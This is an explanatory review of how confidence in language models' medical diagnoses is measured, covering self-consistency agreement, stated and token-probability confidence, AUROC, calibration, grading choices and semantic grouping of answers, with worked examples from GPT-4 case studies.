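# Self-Consistency Agreement and Intrinsic Confidence as Signals of Correct Diagnoses by Language Models

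## Confidence signals for a diagnosis made by a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a description of a patient, it can give a diagnosis and an argument for it, but the argument tends to sound equally sure whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Researchers therefore look for a confidence signal, which is a number computed from the model's behaviour that is higher when the diagnosis is correct. With a good signal, a doctor would know which diagnoses to check first.

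*Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (Kotelanski, Gallo and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, misdiagnosed. A newborn boy, delivered at 40 weeks after an unremarkable pregnancy, was very weak and fed poorly. He had poor muscle tone, a weak cry and an enlarged tongue, and an ultrasound showed thickened heart muscle. GPT-4 listed four possibilities: congenital myopathies (inborn muscle diseases), metabolic disorders, spinal muscular atrophy and congenital hypothyroidism. It rated metabolic disorders less likely, stating that they typically do not thicken the heart muscle. It then settled on a congenital myopathy but named infantile botulism. The correct diagnosis was acid maltase deficiency, a metabolic disorder.

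Infantile botulism is poisoning by a bacterial toxin. Kotelanski and colleagues point out that it is not a congenital myopathy and is not associated with a thickened heart. The rationale's second error is worse. Acid maltase deficiency, or Pompe disease, is a metabolic disorder. Leo, Barchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *An uncommon case of neonatal asphyxia associated with infantile-onset Pompe disease* that a missing enzyme lets glycogen, the body's stored sugar, build up inside cells, doing the most damage in the heart and other muscles. The infantile form causes floppiness, a massively enlarged heart and sometimes a large tongue. GPT-4 had rated the right category less likely because of a finding that supported it, and the tone of the rationale gave no sign of the mistake.

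Reading a model's reasoning can help a clinician catch a wrong diagnosis. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, examined 100 GPT-4 rationales and found false logic in 65% of those behind wrong answers and 18% of those behind correct ones. But about a third of the wrong answers had no such flaw, and spotting a flaw takes knowledge that the person asking may not have. A plausible argument is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. In *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, every model tested except MedAlpaca gave logical-sounding reasons for whichever diagnosis it chose, even when it was offered only wrong options.

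### How repeated answers come to differ

Several candidate signals depend on how a model produces text. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

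A program that always picks the most probable token will write the same text every time it receives the same prompt. Most systems instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program divides each score by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so that token *i* with score *u*ᵢ gets the probability exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ⱼ/τ) over all tokens *j*. For the four words in the textbook, the effect is this:

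| Temperature | *all* | *the* | *your* | *that* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Kotelanski and colleagues describe their setting of 1.0 as high. It is high compared with the lower settings common in practice, but it adds no randomness beyond what those probabilities contain. Small differences between runs can still grow, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. A run that happens to begin with metabolic disease may end at a different diagnosis from one that begins with muscle disease.

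There is more room for such divergence when the model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning before its final answer. Researchers first obtained these chains by prompting. Kotelanski and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example that reasoned step by step from mouth ulcers, genital ulcers and joint pain to Behçet's disease. They then asked it to reason the same way about a new case and give a single diagnosis in under ten words. This technique can improve accuracy as well as show the model's reasoning. Savage and colleagues removed the answer options from exam questions and found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, got 31% right without a chain of thought and 46% with one. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought without being prompted to.

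*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that uses the variation between a model's runs. It samples many chains of thought for one question and takes a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning, however different, should lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones should lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that solution, adjusted for length, gave an accuracy of 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model had assigned nearly equal probabilities to its solutions.

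Wang and colleagues used the vote mainly to get more answers right, but in their additional studies they also observed that the share of samples agreeing with the majority correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested that a low share could serve as a warning. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to medicine in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. They sampled 41 answers to each question in a medical exam set from Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained to follow instructions, and withheld the answer when too few samples matched. With 45% of the questions withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with the model's best accuracy of 67.6% on the full set. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary.

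Later work has made the original suggestion look optimistic. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of vote shares outside medicine, found a positive correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve settings, but none was above 0.6. The weak point is the hypothesis that errors are scattered, because if a model makes the same mistake on every run, the wrong answer gets all the votes.

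### Four candidate signals

Self-consistency agreement, or agreement for short, is the share of repeated answers to one case that give the most common diagnosis. If 8 of 11 runs give Pompe disease, agreement is 8/11, or 0.73. Measuring it requires many runs but only the text of the answers. Verbal confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the model writes when asked how confident it is, which requires at most one extra query. Kotelanski and colleagues sent GPT-4 the case again with its earlier diagnosis and asked for the percent chance that the diagnosis was correct. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer while generating it. It requires only one run, but the user must have access to the model's token probabilities. The length of the chain of thought can be measured by counting the characters in one run, though Kotelanski and colleagues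 averaged it over 11 runs. They expected longer responses to contain more complex reasoning that was more often correct.

Which of these signals a hospital could use depends on whether it has access to the model's probabilities. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) implements 27 ways of estimating confidence on medical cases. Eleven work from text alone. The other 16 need the model's internal values, and the paper treats them as usable only with open-source models. That is a little strict, since some commercial services return token probabilities, but a buyer cannot count on it. The categories of signal also overlap. Five of the 16 methods combine repeated sampling with token probabilities, and P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true or false, then uses the probability of the word "true".

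Measuring agreement takes the most computation, since eleven runs use roughly eleven times as much as one. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, though they found that 5 or 10 samples captured most of the gain in accuracy. That few may not be enough for a usable confidence signal, because five runs can produce only a handful of distinct vote shares.

Researchers have used the term "intrinsic confidence" in conflicting ways. Kotelanski and colleagues (2023) use it for the percentage that GPT-4 states, which they contrast with agreement. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use it for a form of agreement. They sample further responses to a question and take the fraction that do not contradict a given sentence. In their usage, phrases such as "I think" should reflect intrinsic confidence but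 are not a measure of it. Below, the term stays close to Kotelanski and colleagues' usage and means the model's confidence in one given answer, either stated in words or read from token probabilities, as opposed to agreement among repeated answers.

Researchers judge any confidence signal by its AUROC and its calibration. AUROC measures how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration measures whether, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

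### The cases researchers test on

The hardest of the common test sets comes from the Case Records series of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each record describes a real patient at length, and an expert then reasons to a diagnosis. The journal publishes the records to teach physicians, so the cases tend to be unusual. Kotelanski and colleagues used the 191 most recent records. Savage and colleagues tested GPT-4 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts on case records and on exam questions without answer options. It got 38% of the case records and 76% of the exam questions right.

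Those exam questions came from MedQA, a dataset that Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) and built from real and mock licensing exams. Its English part has 12,723 four-option questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells but grows no bacteria in culture, and the answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Many MedQA questions ask for something other than a diagnosis, such as the best treatment, the next test, or the gene mutation associated with a patient's disease. Savage and colleagues kept only questions that ask for a diagnosis, to simplify prompt design.

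MedMCQA results also need caution as evidence about diagnosis, but they seldom get it. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams across 21 subjects. Diagnosis is only one of its question types; *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, also lists factual recall, treatment, definitions and mathematical reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) labels the dataset "Medical Diagnosis", but by its own breakdown the 6,150 test questions are 20% dentistry, 16% physiology, biochemistry and anatomy combined, and 6% general medicine. Good performance on MedMCQA therefore shows that a confidence signal works on questions of medical knowledge, and is weaker evidence that it works on diagnosis than the label implies.

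*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of about 1.3 million artificial patients, each with one of 49 diseases that can present with a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. A program draws a disease for each patient, then draws symptoms and medical history at the rates listed for that disease, age and sex in a database compiled from over 20,000 medical papers. The true diagnosis is therefore certain, which is rare in a clinic. Ren and colleagues converted 171 of these patients into written consultations and revealed each one in stages, from a single exchange up to the full conversation, to see whether confidence rose as the evidence came in.

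Two decisions in building DDXPlus limit its usefulness for evaluating confidence signals. Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised the rates of very rare diseases to a minimum of 10% so that these diseases would appear in the data, and a signal calibrated on that mix may not be calibrated for real patients. They also excluded every patient for whom a commercial rule-based system failed to list the true disease among its candidates. Some of those patients had too few symptoms to support a diagnosis, and a warning of low confidence would have been most useful for them.

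The form of the answer matters as much as the source of the case. In a multiple-choice question, the right diagnosis is always among the options, a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time, and a program can count votes and grade answers by comparing letters. Having few options also guarantees some agreement. If a model answers a four-option question eleven times, at least one option must get three or more votes, whereas eleven free-text answers can name eleven different diseases. Wang and colleagues designed self-consistency for fixed answer sets and said that using it on open-ended text would first require some measure of whether two answers agree.

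For free-text diagnoses, people have often judged which answers mean the same thing. Kotelanski and colleagues grouped GPT-4's answers by hand, putting "lyme disease-induced heart block" together with "lyme disease-induced carditis", for example. Two physicians then independently graded each final answer, and a third settled disagreements. Differences in wording also affect token probability. Pompe disease, acid maltase deficiency and glycogen storage disease type II are three names for one illness. A model may give the illness a high probability but divide it among the names, so the name it writes has a lower probability than the diagnosis as a whole.

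## Scoring a confidence signal with AUROC

Once graders have marked each diagnosis right or wrong, researchers can measure how well a confidence signal separates the two groups. Most use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Ilia and Aziz (2026, *A Tale of Two Error Categories*) found that about 60% of 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text used it. Radiologists adopted the measure decades before language models existed, to describe how well a reader distinguishes abnormal scans from normal ones. Here, correct diagnoses correspond to abnormal scans, and confidence corresponds to the reader's suspicion that a scan is abnormal.

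### From thresholds to pairs

Suppose a model diagnoses ten patients, with 11 runs for each, and we take the most common diagnosis for each patient. This diagnosis is correct for four patients, with 11, 11, 9 and 6 runs agreeing on it. It is wrong for the other six, with 11, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 runs agreeing. A doctor could set a threshold, accept every diagnosis with at least that much agreement, and check the rest. At each threshold, the doctor accepts a share of the correct diagnoses (the true positive rate) and a share of the wrong ones (the false positive rate).

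| Accept if at least this many runs agree | Correct diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The ROC curve plots the share of correct diagnoses the doctor accepts against the share of wrong ones the doctor accepts. It runs from (0, 0), where the doctor accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where the doctor accepts everything. For these ten patients, the area under the curve is 0.83. If the signal were unrelated to correctness, the doctor would accept correct and wrong diagnoses at the same rate, so the curve would follow the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. The area would be 1 if the signal ranked every correct diagnosis above every wrong one.

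Counting pairs gives the same number and is easier to interpret. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Here, four correct and six wrong diagnoses make 24 pairs. A pair scores one point if the correct diagnosis has more votes and half a point if the two tie. Each of the two correct diagnoses with 11 votes has more votes than five wrong ones and ties with the sixth, so each scores 5.5. The correct diagnosis with 9 votes has more than five wrong ones, and the one with 6 votes has more than four. The total is 20 out of 24, or 0.83.

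### Ties in a coarse signal

Ties matter more when a signal has few levels. If the doctor records only whether all 11 runs agreed, ten of the 24 pairs are in the right order, two are in the wrong order and 12 are tied. The score is then 16 out of 24, or 0.67, down from 0.83, although the model's answers are the same. Merging levels can also leave the score unchanged. Recording only whether at least 6 runs agreed turns three correctly ordered pairs and three wrongly ordered ones into ties, so the score stays at 0.83. But a useful signal has more pairs in the right order than in the wrong order, so ties usually move its score towards 0.5. A signal with the same value for every patient ties every pair and scores exactly 0.5.

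Hanley and McNeil had one reader rate 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Comparing the ratings across pairs of normal and abnormal scans gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.893, and fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911. The difference is small because five levels were enough for that reader.

Agreement over two runs has only two levels, since the runs either match or do not. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the AUROC of agreement on 818 multiple-choice health questions. Averaged over three reasoning models, it was 0.634 with two runs, 0.695 with five and 0.718 with eight. Part of that rise comes from fewer ties, and the rest comes from a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer.

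### What AUROC leaves out: calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it would stay the same if a model halved every confidence it stated. Del and colleagues chose it partly because models often state percentages on the wrong scale, and because agreement is a vote share that isn't meant as a probability. However, a doctor who reads "90%" on a screen will take it as a probability, and AUROC doesn't measure whether that probability is accurate.

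Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the stated numbers are from the observed accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k* and *N* is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

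Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. For example, a model gives five answers a confidence of 90% and gets three right, and gives five others 60% and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.25. The table compares this with three other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence in the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
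|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.305 |
| 45% and 30%, all values halved | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.256 |
| 60% and 40%, matched to accuracy | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 50% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

As the last row shows, a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated by ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor choose which diagnoses to check. The Brier score does distinguish the last two rows, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. For the same reason, it can mislead about discrimination. The constant 50% gets a better Brier score than the original percentages, even though the original percentages rank the answers slightly better than chance.

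Average confidence minus accuracy is simpler than expected calibration error (ECE). It is positive when a model is overconfident on average, but overconfidence in some bins can cancel out underconfidence in others. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested nine model configurations on 172 Spanish exam questions in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the difference was only −0.02 because of this canceling, while its ECE was 0.112. ECE is also rough in small samples. The same team calculated it with ten bins on 52 diagnostic cases, about five cases per bin, and gave no confidence intervals.

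### Which answer to grade, and who grades it

All these scores depend on answers being marked right or wrong, and studies differ in which answer they grade. Kotelanski and colleagues graded the most common diagnosis of the 11 runs. Madrid-García and colleagues ran every model three times and graded the first run. Ilia and Aziz graded an answer generated at temperature 0, then computed some of their signals from ten more answers generated at temperature 1.

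Suppose that 7 of 11 runs give Pompe disease, the correct diagnosis, and the other 4, including the first run, give botulism. Grading the majority answer gives a correct diagnosis with an agreement of 7/11. Grading the first run gives a wrong diagnosis, and its signal could be either the agreement for the case, 7/11, or the share of runs that match the graded answer, 4/11. Using 7/11 makes the case count against agreement as a signal, even though most runs were correct. Two studies that make these choices differently can therefore correctly report different AUROCs for the same model on the same patients.

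Free-text diagnoses also require a judgement about what counts as correct. The physicians in Kotelanski and colleagues' study accepted an answer if it was "equally correct and specific" compared with the journal's diagnosis. By that standard, any synonym for Pompe disease is correct, but a strict grader would reject "glycogen storage disease" because the term, though accurate, covers a family of illnesses. Such answers could lower the AUROC of agreement, since a model may well name the broad category on every run. The team finished grouping similar answers before grading any, so the grades could not influence the groups.

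Physicians are expensive, and most researchers outside medicine use software. In Ilia and Aziz's survey 91% of the papers used an automated grader, and only 23% of those checked it against human judgement. Some graders compare the words of the answer with a reference, while others ask a second language model. Random grading errors have a predictable effect, which Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derived. If the grader flips each mark with probability *p*, then

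noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With a 10% error rate, an AUROC of 0.77 falls by about 0.05 and one of 0.71 by about 0.04. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between a good signal and a mediocre one, but they do not reverse their order in a large enough sample.

Systematic grading errors can reverse the ranking of signals, for example when a grader favours answers of a certain length and a signal also depends on length. Ilia and Aziz compared seven signals on 300 general-knowledge questions, using a person's grades as the standard. On one set of questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the best signal by human grading was the share of further samples that did not contradict the answer. Its average rank was 1.5 with good automated graders and 6.3 out of seven with bad ones. Exact word matching was among the bad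 graders in at least one of their settings. It would also mark "acid maltase deficiency" wrong against "Pompe disease", although both names refer to the same disease.

A researcher could also exploit the differences between graders. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each signal in turn, the share of comparisons in which the lowest token probability in the answer was among the top three signals rose from 12.5% to 50%. They recommend computing AUROC separately with several model graders and averaging the results. The standard deviation of the estimate can reach 0.04 with one grader, and they found that using four roughly halves it.

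### Pooled and within-question AUROC

In the ten-patient example, each patient contributes one diagnosis, so every pair compares two patients. If a study scores several answers per patient, some pairs compare two answers to the same case. AUROC can then reflect both how well the signal separates easy cases from hard ones and how well it separates correct from incorrect answers to the same case. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The first question has nine correct answers, and all ten answers score 1. The second has one correct answer, and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because every pair is tied. The signal identifies the easy question but doesn't help choose among the answers to either one.

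Real signals show a milder form of this pattern. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures based on token probabilities with five models on mathematics and science questions. In every combination, the measure was better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, also computed AUROC within each question and averaged the results. Verbal confidence scored between 0.44 and 0.61 across their 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

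The appropriate version depends on the decision. A hospital deciding which patients' diagnoses need a second look needs a signal that works across cases. If a program is picking one of several diagnoses for the same patient, the signal has to work within a case. A high score across cases is weak evidence that a signal works within one. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of confidence to weight the votes in self-consistency. The one with the lowest ECE, a plain yes or no from the model, saved the fewest samples. P(True) had six times the ECE but saved the most, because it was best at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

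Pooling different datasets distorts AUROC in a similar way. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled results but does not rely on them, because they mix discrimination within each dataset with differences in difficulty between datasets. The effect can be large in medicine. GPT-4 got 76% of Savage and colleagues' exam questions right but only 38% of their case records. A signal that gave every exam question a 1 and every case record a 0 could not separate correct from incorrect diagnoses within either dataset, yet its AUROC on a pool of 100 exam questions and 100 case records would be 0.69.

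The number of options also matters, because a lucky guess is marked correct just like a known answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculated the highest possible AUROC for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, got 38.6% right on a set of hard four-option science questions. Under that assumption, more than half of its correct answers were guesses, and no signal could exceed 0.735. The AUROC of its agreement was 0.605, which is still poor, but less poor relative to 0.735 than to 1. AUROCs from multiple-choice questions and free-text diagnoses are therefore not directly comparable.

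### How precise an AUROC is

An AUROC from a few hundred cases is an estimate, and another sample of patients would give a somewhat different value. Hanley and McNeil derived an approximate standard error that needs only the AUROC, *A*, and the numbers of correct and wrong answers, *C* and *W*:

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*C* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*W* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*C* × *W*)}

with *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ is the probability that two random correct answers both rank above one random wrong answer, and *Q*₂ the probability that one correct answer ranks above two wrong ones. These terms are needed because the pairs are not independent: a single wrong diagnosis with 11 votes affects every pair it belongs to.

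Kotelanski and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.77 for agreement and 0.71 for intrinsic confidence, with 80 correct diagnoses and 111 wrong ones, but gave no standard errors. The standard errors, calculated for this report from those numbers, are about 0.036 for agreement and 0.039 for intrinsic confidence, which give 95% intervals of 0.70 to 0.84 and 0.63 to 0.79. Both signals are therefore clearly better than chance. The calculation is approximate because the formula assumes few ties, and agreement over 11 runs has many.

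The overlap between the intervals does not show whether agreement is the better signal, because both signals scored the same 191 diagnoses. An unusually easy set of patients would tend to raise both AUROCs, and that shared variation cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The more correlated the two estimates are, the smaller the standard error of their difference. If the AUROCs came from separate patients, the difference of 0.06 would have a standard error of about 0.053 and could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.037, and the difference is still not significant at the 5% level. It becomes significant if the correlation exceeds about 0.66.

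A paired test estimates this correlation from the individual cases. Hanley and McNeil described one in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), but their test assumes that the underlying ratings follow normal distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson removed that assumption in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (1988). For each correct answer, their method calculates the share of wrong answers it outranks, and for each wrong answer, the share of correct answers that outrank it. It does this for both signals, then estimates the standard error of the difference between the AUROCs from how the shares vary together. Kotelanski and colleagues did not report a paired test, but anyone could run one using the values for each case in their supplementary file.

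Small studies will often miss real differences in AUROC. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, when each signal is tested on a separate group of cases, a study needs 286 correct and 286 wrong cases per signal for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.70 and 0.775 with a one-sided test. A paired comparison, which tests both signals on the same cases, needs fewer. Repeated answers to one question do not count as extra cases, so Althoubi resampled whole problems rather than single answers when estimating uncertainty.

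### From a ranking to a decision

A risk-coverage curve is closer than AUROC to what a hospital would experience. It shows how the error rate among the remaining answers changes as the researcher raises the confidence threshold and sets aside more answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines coverage as the share of answers at or above the threshold, and selective risk as the share of those that are wrong.

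For the ten patients at the start, accepting every diagnosis gives 100% coverage and 40% accuracy. Requiring at least 6 matching runs keeps six diagnoses, of which four are right (67%). Requiring at least 9 keeps four, of which three are right (75%). Requiring all 11 keeps three, of which two are right (67%), because the model gave one patient the same wrong diagnosis on every run. No threshold gives an accuracy above 75%, even though the AUROC is 0.83.

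Whether that is useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that a missed error does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary check, and that a check always finds the error. The doctor should then accept a diagnosis unchecked only if its chance of being wrong is below 10%. No threshold brings the error rate among unchecked diagnoses close to that, so the doctor should check all ten patients, as without the signal. Hanley and McNeil noted in 1982 that the area under the curve measures the potential to discriminate, but doesn't account for the real mix of cases or the relative harm of the two kinds of error.

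Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The version in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) ranks the answers by confidence and averages the error rates among the top one, the top two, and so on through the full set. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a perfect signal gives an AURC of about 0.22 for a model that is right 42% of the time, while a random signal gives 0.10 for a model that is right 90% of the time. AURC is therefore reasonable for comparing complete systems but poor for comparing signals from different models.

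In the rheumatology study, Jev 1.13, a model that returns a probability for each listed option without writing any text, answered 172 exam questions in English. Accepting only answers with a probability of at least 0.90 kept 77% of them, and 98.5% of those were right. On the 52 diagnostic cases whose correct diagnosis was among the options, the same threshold kept 13 answers (25%), and 11 of them were right. Madrid-García and colleagues also ran 18 cases in which every option was wrong. For six of the nine model configurations, the threshold would still have accepted at least one of these wrong answers. AUROC is undefined on those 18 cases because it needs both correct and wrong answers.

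Confidence can also rank answers well without changing the outcome of a vote. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five runs give the same wrong answer, each with a confidence of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a confidence of 2. The ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer still wins a confidence-weighted vote by 4 to 2. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, with eight runs per problem, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

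Taubenfeld and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, but the two results are compatible. With ten runs, their best weighting method improved accuracy by about 1% in relative terms, an effect that a test on Althoubi's 1,171 problems could easily miss. Extra runs add so little accuracy to a plain vote at that point that it needed 18.6 runs on average to match the weighted vote, which therefore used 46% less computation. That saving could matter to whoever pays for the runs, but the weighting would leave nearly all the diagnoses unchanged.

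## Measuring agreement across repeated answers

A language model's answer depends partly on random token sampling. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested four models on 730 cases about cancer drugs and genetic resistance, running each case three times at a temperature of 1. The three verdicts matched in only 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Yet the share of resistance cases in which a model endorsed the drug changed by at most 4.8 percentage points between rounds. This noise is therefore tolerable for a researcher comparing models, but not for a doctor treating one patient. Measuring agreement makes use of the noise by counting how often the verdict changes.

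### From eleven runs to one number

The researcher sends the same case to the model *K* times at a temperature above zero, extracts the diagnosis from each reply, and groups the diagnoses that mean the same thing. The largest group supplies both the answer and the signal:

agreement = max(*n*₁, *n*₂, …) / *K*

where *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on are the numbers of runs in each group. Suppose 11 runs on a patient with a slow heartbeat give these diagnoses:

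| Diagnosis | Runs |
|---|---|
| Lyme heart block | 4 |
| Lyme carditis | 3 |
| Sarcoidosis | 3 |
| Giant cell myocarditis | 1 |

Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks, can inflame the heart (carditis), which can interrupt its electrical signals (heart block). Sarcoidosis and giant cell myocarditis, two other inflammatory diseases, can do the same. A program that compares only the wording counts four different diagnoses, and the most common appears in 4 of the 11 answers, so agreement is 0.36. A physician who groups the two Lyme diagnoses gets 7 of 11, or 0.64.

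Grouping can change the diagnosis as well as the signal. If four runs had said sarcoidosis and three Lyme heart block, with the rest as before, sarcoidosis would win 4 to 3 without grouping and lose 6 to 4 with it. The difference would matter to the patient because doctors treat Lyme disease with antibiotics and sarcoidosis with drugs that suppress the immune system.

A smaller problem with extraction is that some replies contain no usable diagnosis. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a second model reads each reply to a multiple-choice question and records an answer letter, or a null response if it can't identify one. If 7 of 11 runs give Lyme carditis and two give nothing usable, agreement is 7/11 when the unusable replies count and 7/9 when they don't. Counting them seems safer, since failing to answer is not a sign of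 confidence.

### Deciding which diagnoses are the same

In the study by Kotelanski and colleagues, one author sorted 2,101 diagnoses into groups by hand, and an attending physician then edited the groups. Diagnoses were grouped together if they were "sufficiently similar", which leaves room for clinical judgement about differences that don't matter but makes the result hard to reproduce. The paper doesn't measure how often two physicians would have formed the same groups. Grouping by hand also wouldn't work on a ward, because it would save no physician time if a physician had to sort eleven answers before the hospital could decide whether a physician should look at the case.

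A second language model can act as the annotator. It receives all the answers in one query, groups them according to its prompt and counts the largest group. The prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026) groups answers that share a diagnosis, a drug or even a drug class, regardless of their level of detail. This grouping may be right for testing medical knowledge, but two drugs of the same class are not always interchangeable for a patient. The paper leaves extensive checking by human experts to future work, arguing that semantic entropy needs a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one.

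A matching rule that is slightly too strict in every case lowers agreement everywhere but may leave the ranking of cases, and so the AUROC, nearly unchanged. An annotator who merges near-synonyms for one patient and splits them for the next can change the ranking. In the Lyme example, merging them instead of splitting them raises agreement from 0.36 to 0.64.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a more formal test, which groups two answers together only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers at a time and asked whether the first entailed the second. To save queries, their program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models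 using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) checked every pair, or 105 pairs for 15 answers. They used the same model to answer the questions and to group the answers, so a gap in its medical knowledge could affect both.

Two-way entailment can separate answers that a physician would group together. Heart block caused by Lyme disease implies Lyme carditis, but Lyme carditis does not imply heart block, since the inflammation may leave the electrical signals intact. A literal judge would therefore keep the two answers apart and report 4/11. Farquhar and colleagues show the same failure on a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the method classed the model as uncertain. Such pairs are common in medicine, for example "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia". *Reducing Large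 Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in obstetrics and gynaecology and found that the grouping succeeded in only 30% of cases, although the entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones.

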